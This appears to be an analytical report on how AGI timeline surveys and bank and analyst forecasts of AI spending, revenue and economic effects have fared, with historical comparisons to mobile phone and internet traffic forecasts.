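AI Impacts asks two groups of respondents different questions about human-level AI, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. One group forecasts "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other forecasts the full automation of labour, when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, gives median forecasts of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

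The 69-year difference is hard to defend, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says the date for full automation is later because full automation also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts defines full automation by whether machines "could be built" for any occupation, which doesn't require firms to adopt them. Respondents may have considered adoption anyway, because the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, unions and customers who prefer a person.

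The difference was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey, and its authors say they don't know why it is so large. A bank could honestly cite the survey for either AGI in 2042 or the full automation of work in 2098. An investor who saw only one of these dates couldn't know that the choice of wording mattered more than anything else in the bank's argument.

AI Impacts also asks the question in two ways. It asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens by a given year. Consistent forecasters would produce the same curve either way. Negele and colleagues note that the surveyed researchers contradicted themselves in places, and advise against treating their dates as precise.

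If AGI is defined more loosely, it can count as already achieved. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3 per cent of researchers said that AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five. But 5.9 per cent also said that superintelligence existed, which suggests that some respondents applied the definitions generously. More than half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since two-thirds said AGI existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18 per cent of respondents must have held both views. Most of them presumably expected a breakthrough that had not yet happened to come within five years.

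### How far the experts have moved

AI Impacts' median forecast for all tasks was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The median for all occupations fell from 2164 to 2116 and then to 2098. AI Impacts points out that researchers answered the 2023 survey only fourteen months after the previous one. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in between. AI Impacts had also widened its sample from two publication venues to six, so a small part of the change may come from asking different people.

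Such large revisions show that the earlier medians were fragile, but not how much further the date should move. Extrapolating from the first two surveys would have suggested hardly any change, while extrapolating from the next two would suggest that the median will keep falling by several years at a time. The survey's age probably matters more, because the 2024 respondents had not seen any of the models released in 2025 and 2026 and might well give an earlier date now.

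The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has changed its mind more slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

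### How their earlier forecasts turned out

In the same wave, panellists forecast METR's measure of the longest software task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had evaluated the model in March, so the panel was partly predicting a result that already existed but that most panellists could not see.

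Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace UBS quotes. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they did not check their two answers against each other. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was much closer to what their own short-range forecast implied.

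The institute has run such exercises since 2022, when it held a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar, who co-wrote an account of the tournament with the institute, describes a four-stage process that rewarded forecasters for accuracy and persuasive reasons. Both groups expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad later than 2025, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard.

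Even the AI Futures Project, which expects AGI much sooner than the panel does, moved its dates slightly earlier in August 2026. Its model originally used METR's task lengths to estimate how much computing an automated programmer would need, although nobody knows what task length such a programmer should be able to handle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added an estimate based on how much AI speeds up human programmers. This estimate extrapolates the growth in the extra speed, which is the speed-up minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, for example, the extra speed is 0.5, and two doublings raise it to 2, making them three times as fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that they also felt somewhat more confident.

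Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7 (close to 2^0.8). Their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of AI's contribution reaching that level by November.

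But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall factor from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2, and the case for a dramatic revision would be much weaker. The group checked its new date with several methods, which mostly gave 2027 or mid-2028. Several of these also rely on Anthropic's reports about its own work or on METR's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

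### Why slow benchmark forecasts don't settle the AGI date

Moving every expert's AGI date earlier to correct for these errors could overcorrect, partly because events that happen sooner than expected are the first to enter the record. If forecasters expect ten events in 2030 and three happen by 2026, all three resolved forecasts will be too late. The other seven events could happen in 2040, but nobody can score those forecasts yet. Questions with a fixed closing date, such as METR's score at the end of 2026, avoid this bias and deserve more weight.

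A benchmark is also only part of what AGI requires. An expert's date can be written as

AGI date = date of the benchmark score + remaining time to AGI.

Suppose an expert expects AI to reach a certain mathematics score in 2030 and AGI to follow fifteen years later, in 2045. If AI reaches the score in 2025, the expert should move the AGI date to 2040 only if a fifteen-year gap still looks right. If AI turns out to be very good at problems with checkable answers but poor at running a project, the expert might lengthen the gap to twenty years and keep the 2045 date. AI's low scores on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

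Errors in benchmark forecasts count against an expert whose long timeline depended on slow progress in mathematics or programming. It is hard to tell from a median whether a timeline depended on this, so the written reasons that the Forecasting Research Institute collects are more useful here than its dates.

### Where the bank dates fall

Almost all bank dates for AGI or something like it fall between 2026 and 2032, at the early end of the table. A better comparison uses the probability that each group gives to such a date. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and about 25 per cent by the early 2030s. On the calculation above, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives AGI only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Forecasters on the stricter Metaculus question put the chance below half until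 October 2032.

These groups would therefore probably give the 2030 date in Deutsche Bank's scenario a low probability, especially because it is for superintelligence rather than AGI. The bank has doubts of its own, so its view is closer to that of the surveyed experts than its headlines suggest. Morgan Stanley was further from them, although its "leap" was too vague for an exact comparison. McKinsey's 2045 date falls between AI Impacts' 2042 and the panel's 2047 only by coincidence, because it is for the adoption of automation, which McKinsey says could happen without AGI.

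Calculated dates are sometimes later than people's judgements. Negele and colleagues summarise a 2023 Epoch AI review that combined forecasts of transformative AI. The judgement-based forecasts had a median in the mid-2040s, and the model-based ones had a median between 2080 and 2090. Several of those models were based on how rarely big scientific goals are reached, or spread their probability over a huge range of computing requirements. Deutsche Bank's calculation reaches its threshold in the early 2030s largely because the bank chose a single, fairly low requirement.

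Definitions explain some of the spread, but their effect varies too much to correct for with a single number of years. The forecast for the stricter Metaculus question is about four years later than for the weaker one, while in AI Impacts' survey the forecast for occupations is 56 years later than for tasks. When the definition is the same, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters differ by only three years.

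The AI Futures Project is the clearest case in which definitions fail to explain the difference. It requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, while the panel requires only the 90th percentile on 90 per cent of tasks. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, more than the panel's median expert gives for 2039, even though the stricter definition should give a later date. The panel also requires the system to be on sale at a limited price and to convince most panellists, but those conditions would have to add more than a decade to account for the difference.

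A bank economist who forecasts modest growth may have the same AGI date in mind as a colleague who writes about superintelligence, because people who assume rapid AI progress do not always expect rapid growth. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In a scenario of moderate AI progress, respondents expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the next five years. Even with rapid progress towards something like AGI, only the AI experts expected growth above 4 per cent a year.

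The largest remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put it at 20 per cent and superforecasters at 8 per cent. The superforecasters' figure apparently rises to 18 per cent if AI first outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Even then, most superforecasters thought such an acceleration unlikely, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks AI is already speeding up its own development. METR's estimate for Anthropic is directly relevant to this disagreement, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its AGI dates months before METR published it.

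## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

Enough time has passed to check some of analysts' forecasts about how much companies would spend on AI, what they would earn from it and how it would affect the economy, but it is too early to check forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. The spending forecasts are the easiest to score because the largest buyers publish their spending every quarter.

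### Capital expenditure

Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) compares the consensus of Wall Street analysts with what the hyperscalers then spent. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that capital expenditure would grow by about 20 per cent that year. It grew by more than 50 per cent in each year.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts total spending at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Analysts had expected growth of 20 per cent in each year, which would have meant about $185 billion in 2024 and $289 billion in 2025. The companies therefore spent about 30 per cent more than expected in 2024 and 44 per cent more in 2025.

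Analysts raised their forecasts for 2026, but not by enough. Their consensus rose from $527 billion in December 2025 to about $540 billion, 31 per cent more than the 2025 total, by the time companies began reporting fourth-quarter results. After hearing the companies' plans, analysts raised it to $667 billion, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. Vanguard now shows $777 billion for the year, part of which must still be an estimate. That is 44 per cent above the $540 billion consensus, so the error was as large as the year before. Goldman and Vanguard may not count exactly the same companies, but their totals for 2025 differ by only about $4 billion.

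The companies underestimated their own spending too. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The total for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. By the end of September, the four had spent more than $515 billion, nearly as much as analysts had predicted the previous December for the whole year. The October range was slightly lower than July's because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. Microsoft attributed the cut to other companies delivering capacity late, so it is not evidence that Microsoft wanted to spend less.

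Analysts would have forecast spending more accurately if they had simply assumed each January that it would grow by the same percentage as in the previous year. Applied to Vanguard's totals, this rule gives $377 billion for 2025 and $718 billion for 2026, both within 10 per cent of the outcome. For 2027 it gives about $1.45 trillion, while the consensus is about $1.1 trillion.

The rule will fail at some point, perhaps soon, and analysts who predict a slowdown will be right. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, came to $62 billion for Fitzgerald's four companies in the year to September, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta together had negative free cash flow of $45 billion in the third quarter, and the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты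 потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. In December 2025 analysts expected annual growth to fall to 25 per cent by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter it was still 84 per cent.

Goldman's strategists came closest for 2026. They noted that spending would have to reach $700 billion to match the late-1990s telecoms boom as a share of the economy. Based on earlier booms, they said the consensus of $527 billion could be as much as $200 billion too low. They offered the resulting $727 billion as an upper possibility rather than a forecast, and Vanguard's figure is still $50 billion higher.

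### Revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

Revenue forecasts are harder to score because some of the revenue figures are much more reliable than others. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. US rules require an audit of the full-year accounts in such a filing, but not the half-year ones. OpenAI is still private, and its figures reach the public through people who have seen them.

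| Company | Latest revenue figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion in 2025 | Full-year accounts in a filing, so audited |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | Same filing, but half-year figures need no audit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Press reports of an investor presentation |
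| OpenAI | $50 billion annualised at the end of November 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | Company-stated |

The larger of OpenAI's two figures is a type of run rate, which is why it exceeds the $40 billion that four quarters at $10 billion would make. According to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Sales grew quickly during the third quarter, so the rate at the end of the quarter was well above the quarter's average.

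OpenAI seems to have been too optimistic about its own sales. In October it expected its revenue run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook. It would have to rise by 40 per cent in December to reach $70 billion. People familiar with the matter mainly blamed the poor reception of one model, GPT-6.2.

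HSBC's forecast from November 2025 is holding up better. It has OpenAI's revenue growing 60 per cent a year from $20 billion, which implies about $32 billion for 2026. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion was almost 50 per cent higher than its second-quarter revenue, which implies about $6.7 billion for the second quarter. If annualised revenue stays at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion. The last three quarters would then total about $29 billion, and adding the first quarter should take the year above $32 billion.

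OpenAI may be further ahead of HSBC's forecast. Its quarterly revenue nearly tripled to $10 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so it was about $3.5 billion in the earlier quarter. The $20 billion for 2025 was therefore probably a run rate, and OpenAI's run rate has since risen by 150 per cent. But most of the period HSBC forecast is still to come, and the last two months have shown that growth can stop suddenly.

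Almost any method would have failed to forecast Anthropic's revenue. It was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the 2025 total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter. An analyst who expected the same growth again, the rule that worked for capital expenditure, would have forecast about $28 billion for the third quarter, but growth slowed to 47 per cent and revenue was $17 billion.

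Whether forecasts of heavy losses at the AI laboratories were right can depend on whether they are judged by net loss or operating loss. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). About $72 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. Its operating loss was only $693 million. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although it shrank relative to revenue (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*).

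Nvidia's sales are easier to predict a few months ahead because customers order chips in advance. Investors expected sales of about $108.9 billion for the quarter to October, and actual sales were $115.8 billion, 6 per cent higher, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. The company expects about $130 billion in the following quarter.

In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that industry-wide revenue from generative AI would rise from $45 billion in 2024 to more than $1 trillion in 2028. At a constant growth rate, revenue would reach roughly $210 billion in 2026. Based on the figures above, OpenAI and Anthropic will together have revenue of about $85 billion this year, so all other companies, including cloud and software firms, would have to bring in about $125 billion.

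It is hard to tell how forecasts of AI revenue have turned out so far, because companies count sales differently. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. If Amazon also counts a sale of Anthropic's model, adding the two companies' figures counts the customer's payment twice. Much of the cloud companies' AI revenue also comes from AI laboratories paying for computing. Anyone scoring Morgan Stanley's forecast in 2028 will have to decide which of these sales to include.

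### What became of the 2024 warnings

In the summer of 2024, several analysts warned that AI might never earn enough to justify its cost. Investors were increasingly worried that the largest technology companies were overspending, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech’s AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024). By then, the hyperscalers had spent $357 billion on capital expenditure and research in a year. They will spend more than twice that on capital expenditure alone in 2026.

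David Cahn of Sequoia Capital estimated that year that the AI industry needed $600 billion in annual revenue, four times the run rate of Nvidia's sales. He generously allowed for $100 billion in actual revenue, which left a shortfall of $500 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, or $430 billion a year, so the same method now gives a required revenue of about $1.7 trillion. OpenAI's run rate and four times Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue add up to about $118 billion, more than Cahn allowed for the entire industry, but the shortfall has still grown in dollars because the required revenue has risen by more.

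In 2024 Cahn's required revenue was nearly 160 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and now it is about 15 times. Whether his warning proves right depends on how long the laboratories' revenue can keep growing faster than chip sales. He gave no date by which the gap between required and actual revenue had to close, so the warning cannot be scored as a forecast. His method also covers less of the market than it did, because it ignores chips that companies such as Google design for themselves.

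Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs made a more testable argument in 2024 and reviewed it in a conversation with colleagues in June 2026. He began by admitting that consumers had taken up AI much faster than he expected, that the technology had made "incredible progress", and that hyperscalers had raised their capital expenditure when he expected them to cut it. But he had been right to advise investors to favour equipment suppliers, since chip makers went on to collect most of the profits.

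Covello said he was "as or more skeptical" about the economics of AI as he had been in 2024. Most consumers still use free versions, so the money has to come from businesses, and many of them have used AI agents on data that isn't ready for them. His colleague Allison Nathan pointed out that he had first given the industry 18 months to two years and was now giving it another two. Covello replied that the short term must become the long term at some point. His reply is fair as economics, but a warning becomes very hard to refute if its deadline is extended each time it passes.

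He did make one new forecast that investors can check, that hyperscalers' shares would do better than chip makers' over the next couple of years. He expected this to happen if businesses started to profit from AI or if hyperscalers spent a little less. Chip makers' shares would do better only if chip makers remained the only companies in the supply chain making money. The autumn results fit that last case fairly well for the hyperscalers, which are using up their cash on data centres while Nvidia's quarterly profit has doubled to $65 billion. Anthropic fits it less well, because its operating margin was 15 per cent in the third quarter, excluding certain costs, so at least one big buyer of computing may be close to making money.

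### Growth, jobs and profits

The best-known forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are too long-range to score. In 2017 PwC forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, more than twice what Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023. Goldman expects measurable effects on American output to begin only in 2027, and if Goldman is right, PwC's forecast was much too early.

Nobody will be able to check PwC's $15.7 trillion figure directly, even in 2030. Statisticians will publish the size of the world economy, but the figure is the difference between that economy and one without AI, which economists can only estimate. They could find all $15.7 trillion or very little of it, depending on how much of the decade's growth they credit to AI.

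Accenture's 2016 forecast, that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035, is easier to test because statisticians measure growth. A country growing at 2 per cent a year would have to reach 4 per cent. If growth stays near 2 per cent, the forecast will have failed, though its defenders could argue that growth would have collapsed without AI. If growth reaches 4 per cent, they will still have to show that AI was the cause. Anyone assessing the forecast would also have to separate the gains from using AI from the growth created by building data centres. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of just under $600 billion in the United States in 2026.

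The evidence so far shows little effect from AI outside the technology industry. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI’s productivity gains are years away*, reports that as of June 2026 the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change in the mix of occupations in the American labour market, or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. This counts against predictions of mass layoffs by now. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because a firm can get more work out of the same staff, and a firm that stops hiring changes the mix of occupations only slowly.

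Profits show a similar pattern. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared profit margins at the seven largest American technology companies with those in the rest of the S&P 500 share index. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the seven companies' margins rose from about 15 to 25 per cent, while the others' stayed at around 10 per cent. This suggests that selling AI has been far more profitable than using it. But margins are a poor measure of productivity, since competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

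Surveys of companies are more positive, depending on who answers. Covello says that in almost every independent survey, staff report smaller benefits from AI than senior executives expect. He acknowledges that both groups have a reason to slant their answers, because executives approved the spending and workers may fear for their jobs. A survey of executives alone will therefore probably exaggerate how much AI has achieved. Covello's colleague George Lee finds the largest gains in young companies that have built their work around AI from the start. These gains may take years to appear in official statistics because such companies employ few people.

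### The forecasts scored

The table covers forecasts from this section and some from earlier ones. "Open" means that the target date has not arrived.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts: hyperscaler capex grows about 20% | Start of 2024 | 2024 | More than 50% | Too low |
| Analysts: hyperscaler capex grows about 20% | Start of 2025 | 2025 | More than 50% | Too low |
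| Analysts: hyperscaler capex of about $540 billion | Early 2026 | 2026 | About $777 billion, partly estimated | Too low |
| Covello: hyperscalers cut capex if their shares lag | 2024 | Within about two years | Shares lagged and capex rose | Wrong |
| Analysts: Nvidia quarterly revenue of $108.9 billion | 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Slightly too low |
| OpenAI: run rate of $70 billion | October 2026 | End of 2026 | $50 billion at end of November | Almost certainly too high |
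| HSBC: OpenAI revenue above $213 billion | November 2025 | 2030 | On or ahead of its path | Open |
| Morgan Stanley: generative AI revenue above $1 trillion | 2025 | 2028 | Depends on which sales count | Open |
| Cahn: $500 billion revenue shortfall | 2024 | None | Larger in dollars, smaller in proportion | Cannot be scored |
| McKinsey: AI understands language as well as the median person in 2027 at the earliest | 2017 | 2027 or later | Reached by 2023, according to McKinsey | Too late |
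| PwC: AI adds $15.7 trillion to world output | 2017 | 2030 | Little measured effect | Open |
| Accenture: AI doubles growth rates | 2016 | 2035 | Little measured effect | Open |
| Morgan Stanley: transformative leap in AI | March 2026 | First half of 2026 | New models, but no stated test | Cannot be scored |

Forecasters have mostly underestimated spending on AI, and McKinsey also underestimated how soon the technology would become capable. Forecasters have more often expected economic effects too early than too late. Lee, who has been consistently more optimistic than Covello, says that businesses have adopted AI more slowly than he hoped. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank made the same complaint about other people's timelines in July 2026. There is less evidence on economic effects than on spending because the dates for most forecasts of economic effects have not yet passed.

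These errors are compatible. A hyperscaler can decide to double its budget in one board meeting, but a hospital or an insurer that buys AI has to reorganise its work before the purchase raises productivity. The fact that analysts underestimated AI spending by 44 per cent is therefore no reason to scale up productivity forecasts in the same way.

### Air Street's published record

Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, ends its annual State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and publicly grades them a year later, which is rare in investment research. It judged two of its 2025 predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. According to the report, each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, and Air Street never edits the wording afterwards.

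With half a point for each partly correct prediction, the 2025 set scored 45 per cent, down from 60 per cent the year before. The drop means little, because a change of one or two verdicts in a set of ten could account for it. Of the 69 predictions since 2018, 33 were judged right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is 48 per cent if only fully correct predictions count and 57 per cent with the half points.

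Air Street publishes its reasons for each verdict, so readers can see where they might disagree. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts two predictions as right. The first was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard. Air Street cites the model Kimi K3, which reached first place in July on a ranking for web development, but admits that this was a lead on one kind of task. The second was that a major laboratory would return to releasing its best models openly. Air Street's examples are Poolside, Nvidia and Reflection, and a strict judge might not call any of them a major AI laboratory. If both verdicts dropped to partly right, the score would fall to 35 per cent.

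One of the failed forecasts was that a large retailer would report that AI agents made more than 5 per cent of its online sales. Air Street could not establish that any had. In an earlier set, from 2024, it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would tail off, but investment more than doubled, to $3 billion. In 2023, by contrast, it forecast too much spending when it expected somebody to spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this forecast wrong in 2024 but says that later events have made that verdict out of date.

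Air Street concludes that its misses were mostly about timing rather than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. The prediction was wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. This is little comfort to investors, who can lose as much money by buying shares three years too early as by buying the wrong ones. Almost any prediction also looks right in direction given enough time.

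The record is also limited because Air Street grades its own predictions and didn't publish probabilities for them in advance. Without probabilities, nobody can check its calibration, which is whether events it considered 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. Getting half of one's predictions right is more impressive if the events were unlikely. Air Street says that most were, but readers can't check this against earlier estimates.

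### Why none of this tests an AGI date

One of Air Street's nine open predictions for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027". It specifies no event or threshold, so it breaks the firm's own rule, and whoever grades it next autumn will have to choose a definition after seeing the result. Air Street also predicts that a team of AI systems will choose its own research agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. This prediction is much better because researchers could run the contest, and the result would be evidence about recursive self-improvement.

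The spending forecasts can be scored precisely, but they are nearly irrelevant to whether AGI is close. Fitzgerald counts no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's latest results. Amazon's managers justified their budget by saying that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Suppose a client thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2032. She thinks spending on this scale had a 60 per cent chance of happening if AGI is that close, and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. After seeing the spending, her probability should be

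(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 34 per cent.

She has learned something, but not much, because companies would probably have built the data centres either way.

Errors in spending forecasts affect the dates that forecasters calculate from computing power. Vanguard's consensus forecast has hyperscaler spending rising to about $1.2 trillion in 2028 and staying close to that level until 2030. If the budget for the largest training cluster follows the same path and stays flat afterwards, while computing per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, laboratories will reach Deutsche Bank's threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP only in the early 2040s. If spending instead keeps growing at its recent rate of 50 per cent a year, they will reach it around the end of 2034, about seven years earlier. Data on capital expenditure cannot show whether 10³⁰ FLOP is enough for an AGI.

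The AI Futures Project's forecast can be tested sooner. The group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown. If that happens, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will have been badly wrong. If it doesn't, the AI Futures Project can reasonably say that it always allowed for a later date, and a client should lower her confidence in its method without dismissing it. Deutsche Bank and Morgan Stanley have given no probabilities for their dates, so clients will learn even less about their forecasts when a year passes.

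## How analysts have forecast earlier technologies, and why they err

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030, but banks and consultancies have forecast new technologies for decades, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Four of the best-known cases are mobile phones, internet traffic, self-driving cars and the metaverse. People remember some of them because the forecasts failed so badly, so larger samples are a better guide to how accurate analysts usually are.

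### Mobile phones

According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was about 109 million, roughly 120 times as many.

The 900,000 figure is better supported than its attribution to McKinsey. *McCaw/AT&T History*, a history of the business that became AT&T Wireless, traces the figure to projections that AT&T filed with the US communications regulator, and does not mention McKinsey. So What?'s newsletter item *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* gives 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world, the version The Economist told in 1999. AT&T may have bought the estimate from McKinsey and then filed it, which would reconcile most of these accounts. The claim that the forecast drove AT&T out of the market is more doubtful, because the company later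 built some of America's first cellular systems, in Chicago and Washington.

*So What?* also gives the reasoning behind the estimate. In the early 1980s, handsets were bulky, batteries ran down quickly, coverage was patchy and calls were expensive. The forecasters wrongly assumed that all of this would stay true for twenty years.

Motorola, which made the phones, was no better at forecasting. In 1980 it projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets by 2000, according to Time's *Shocker in 1980 Motorola had no idea where the phone market*. Time says the national total turned out to be 400 times as high. The correct figure is about 525 times, but both ratios exaggerate the error because they compare a forecast for ten markets with the total for the whole country.

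Forecasts stayed too low even after the phones had proved popular. According to RCR Wireless, America passed a million subscribers less than four years after the commercial launch in October 1983, so it reached the forecast for 2000 about thirteen years early. By 1991 it had 7.5 million. Arthur D. Little (1992), a consultancy, reported expectations that Japan would grow from 1.1 million subscribers in 1991 to 8 million in 2000, about 25 per cent a year. Japan had more than 60 million by then.

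Tim Kelly of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, tried to explain these errors around the start of 1996 in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*. He found that equipment makers, network operators and consultancies had all underestimated demand for a decade. One reason was that sales of a new product usually speed up and then slow down as the market fills, so forecasters who see growth slowing expect the market to level off soon. Mobile growth slowed but picked up again in 1993, as digital networks opened, new operators cut prices and shops began selling handsets to ordinary households. Forecasts only two years old were already "hopelessly out of date". Kelly added that it was hard to model how many people would buy a mobile instead of a landline, as some teenagers and many Cambodians were doing.

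AT&T's forecast was more than a hundred times too low, but it was still high enough to show that cellular licences were cheap, and Craig McCaw made a fortune from it. McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, found the projections in 1981 and used AT&T's data to persuade bankers that the licences were worth far more than their price of $4.50 for each person living in the area. In 1989 his company paid $350 a person to take over a competitor. AT&T then had to buy its way back into the business through an $11.5 billion merger with McCaw's company.

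By 2001 some forecasters had become much bolder. The investment bank Unterberg, Towbin projected that 600 million people would use data services on wireless phones within five years, up from about 30 million in 2000, according to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*. The following year AT&T Wireless postponed its faster network and cut the planned launch from thirteen cities to four. Whether the forecast came true depends mainly on whether text messages count as data.

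### Internet traffic

In the late 1990s, executives, officials and journalists repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or every three or four months. Doubling every hundred days would mean growing more than twelvefold a year. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, used the claim in 2000 to convince financial analysts that America could not possibly lay enough optical fibre to meet demand.

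In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that traffic on America's main networks was only about doubling each year. Traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, growing about a hundredfold over the two years, but then returned to its earlier pace. It rose from about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996 to between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000, a 13- to 23-fold increase. Doubling every hundred days would have multiplied it by about 25,000.

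Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error without any new data. Networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown 17 million-fold. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million internet users would then have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000.

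The claim came partly from confusing traffic with capacity. Odlyzko (2010) told a mailing list of network engineers that executives at UUNet, one of the largest network companies, were mostly talking about how much their own network could carry. UUNet also multiplied the speed of each link by its length, so a longer cable raised the figure even if nobody sent more data. On the link between Switzerland's academic network and America, capacity grew by 165 per cent a year from 1996 to early 2001, or about a hundredfold in total, while traffic grew by 88 per cent a year, or about twentyfold.

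The claim then spread by quotation. A 1998 US Commerce Department paper credited it to UUNet, citing a software company's paper that credited it to a UUNet executive. In *Internet traffic growth*, Odlyzko notes that Business Week and a former head of the US communications regulator later repeated it, and that nobody offered hard data. According to CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, there were no real figures after 1995, when the government-funded network that published them closed.

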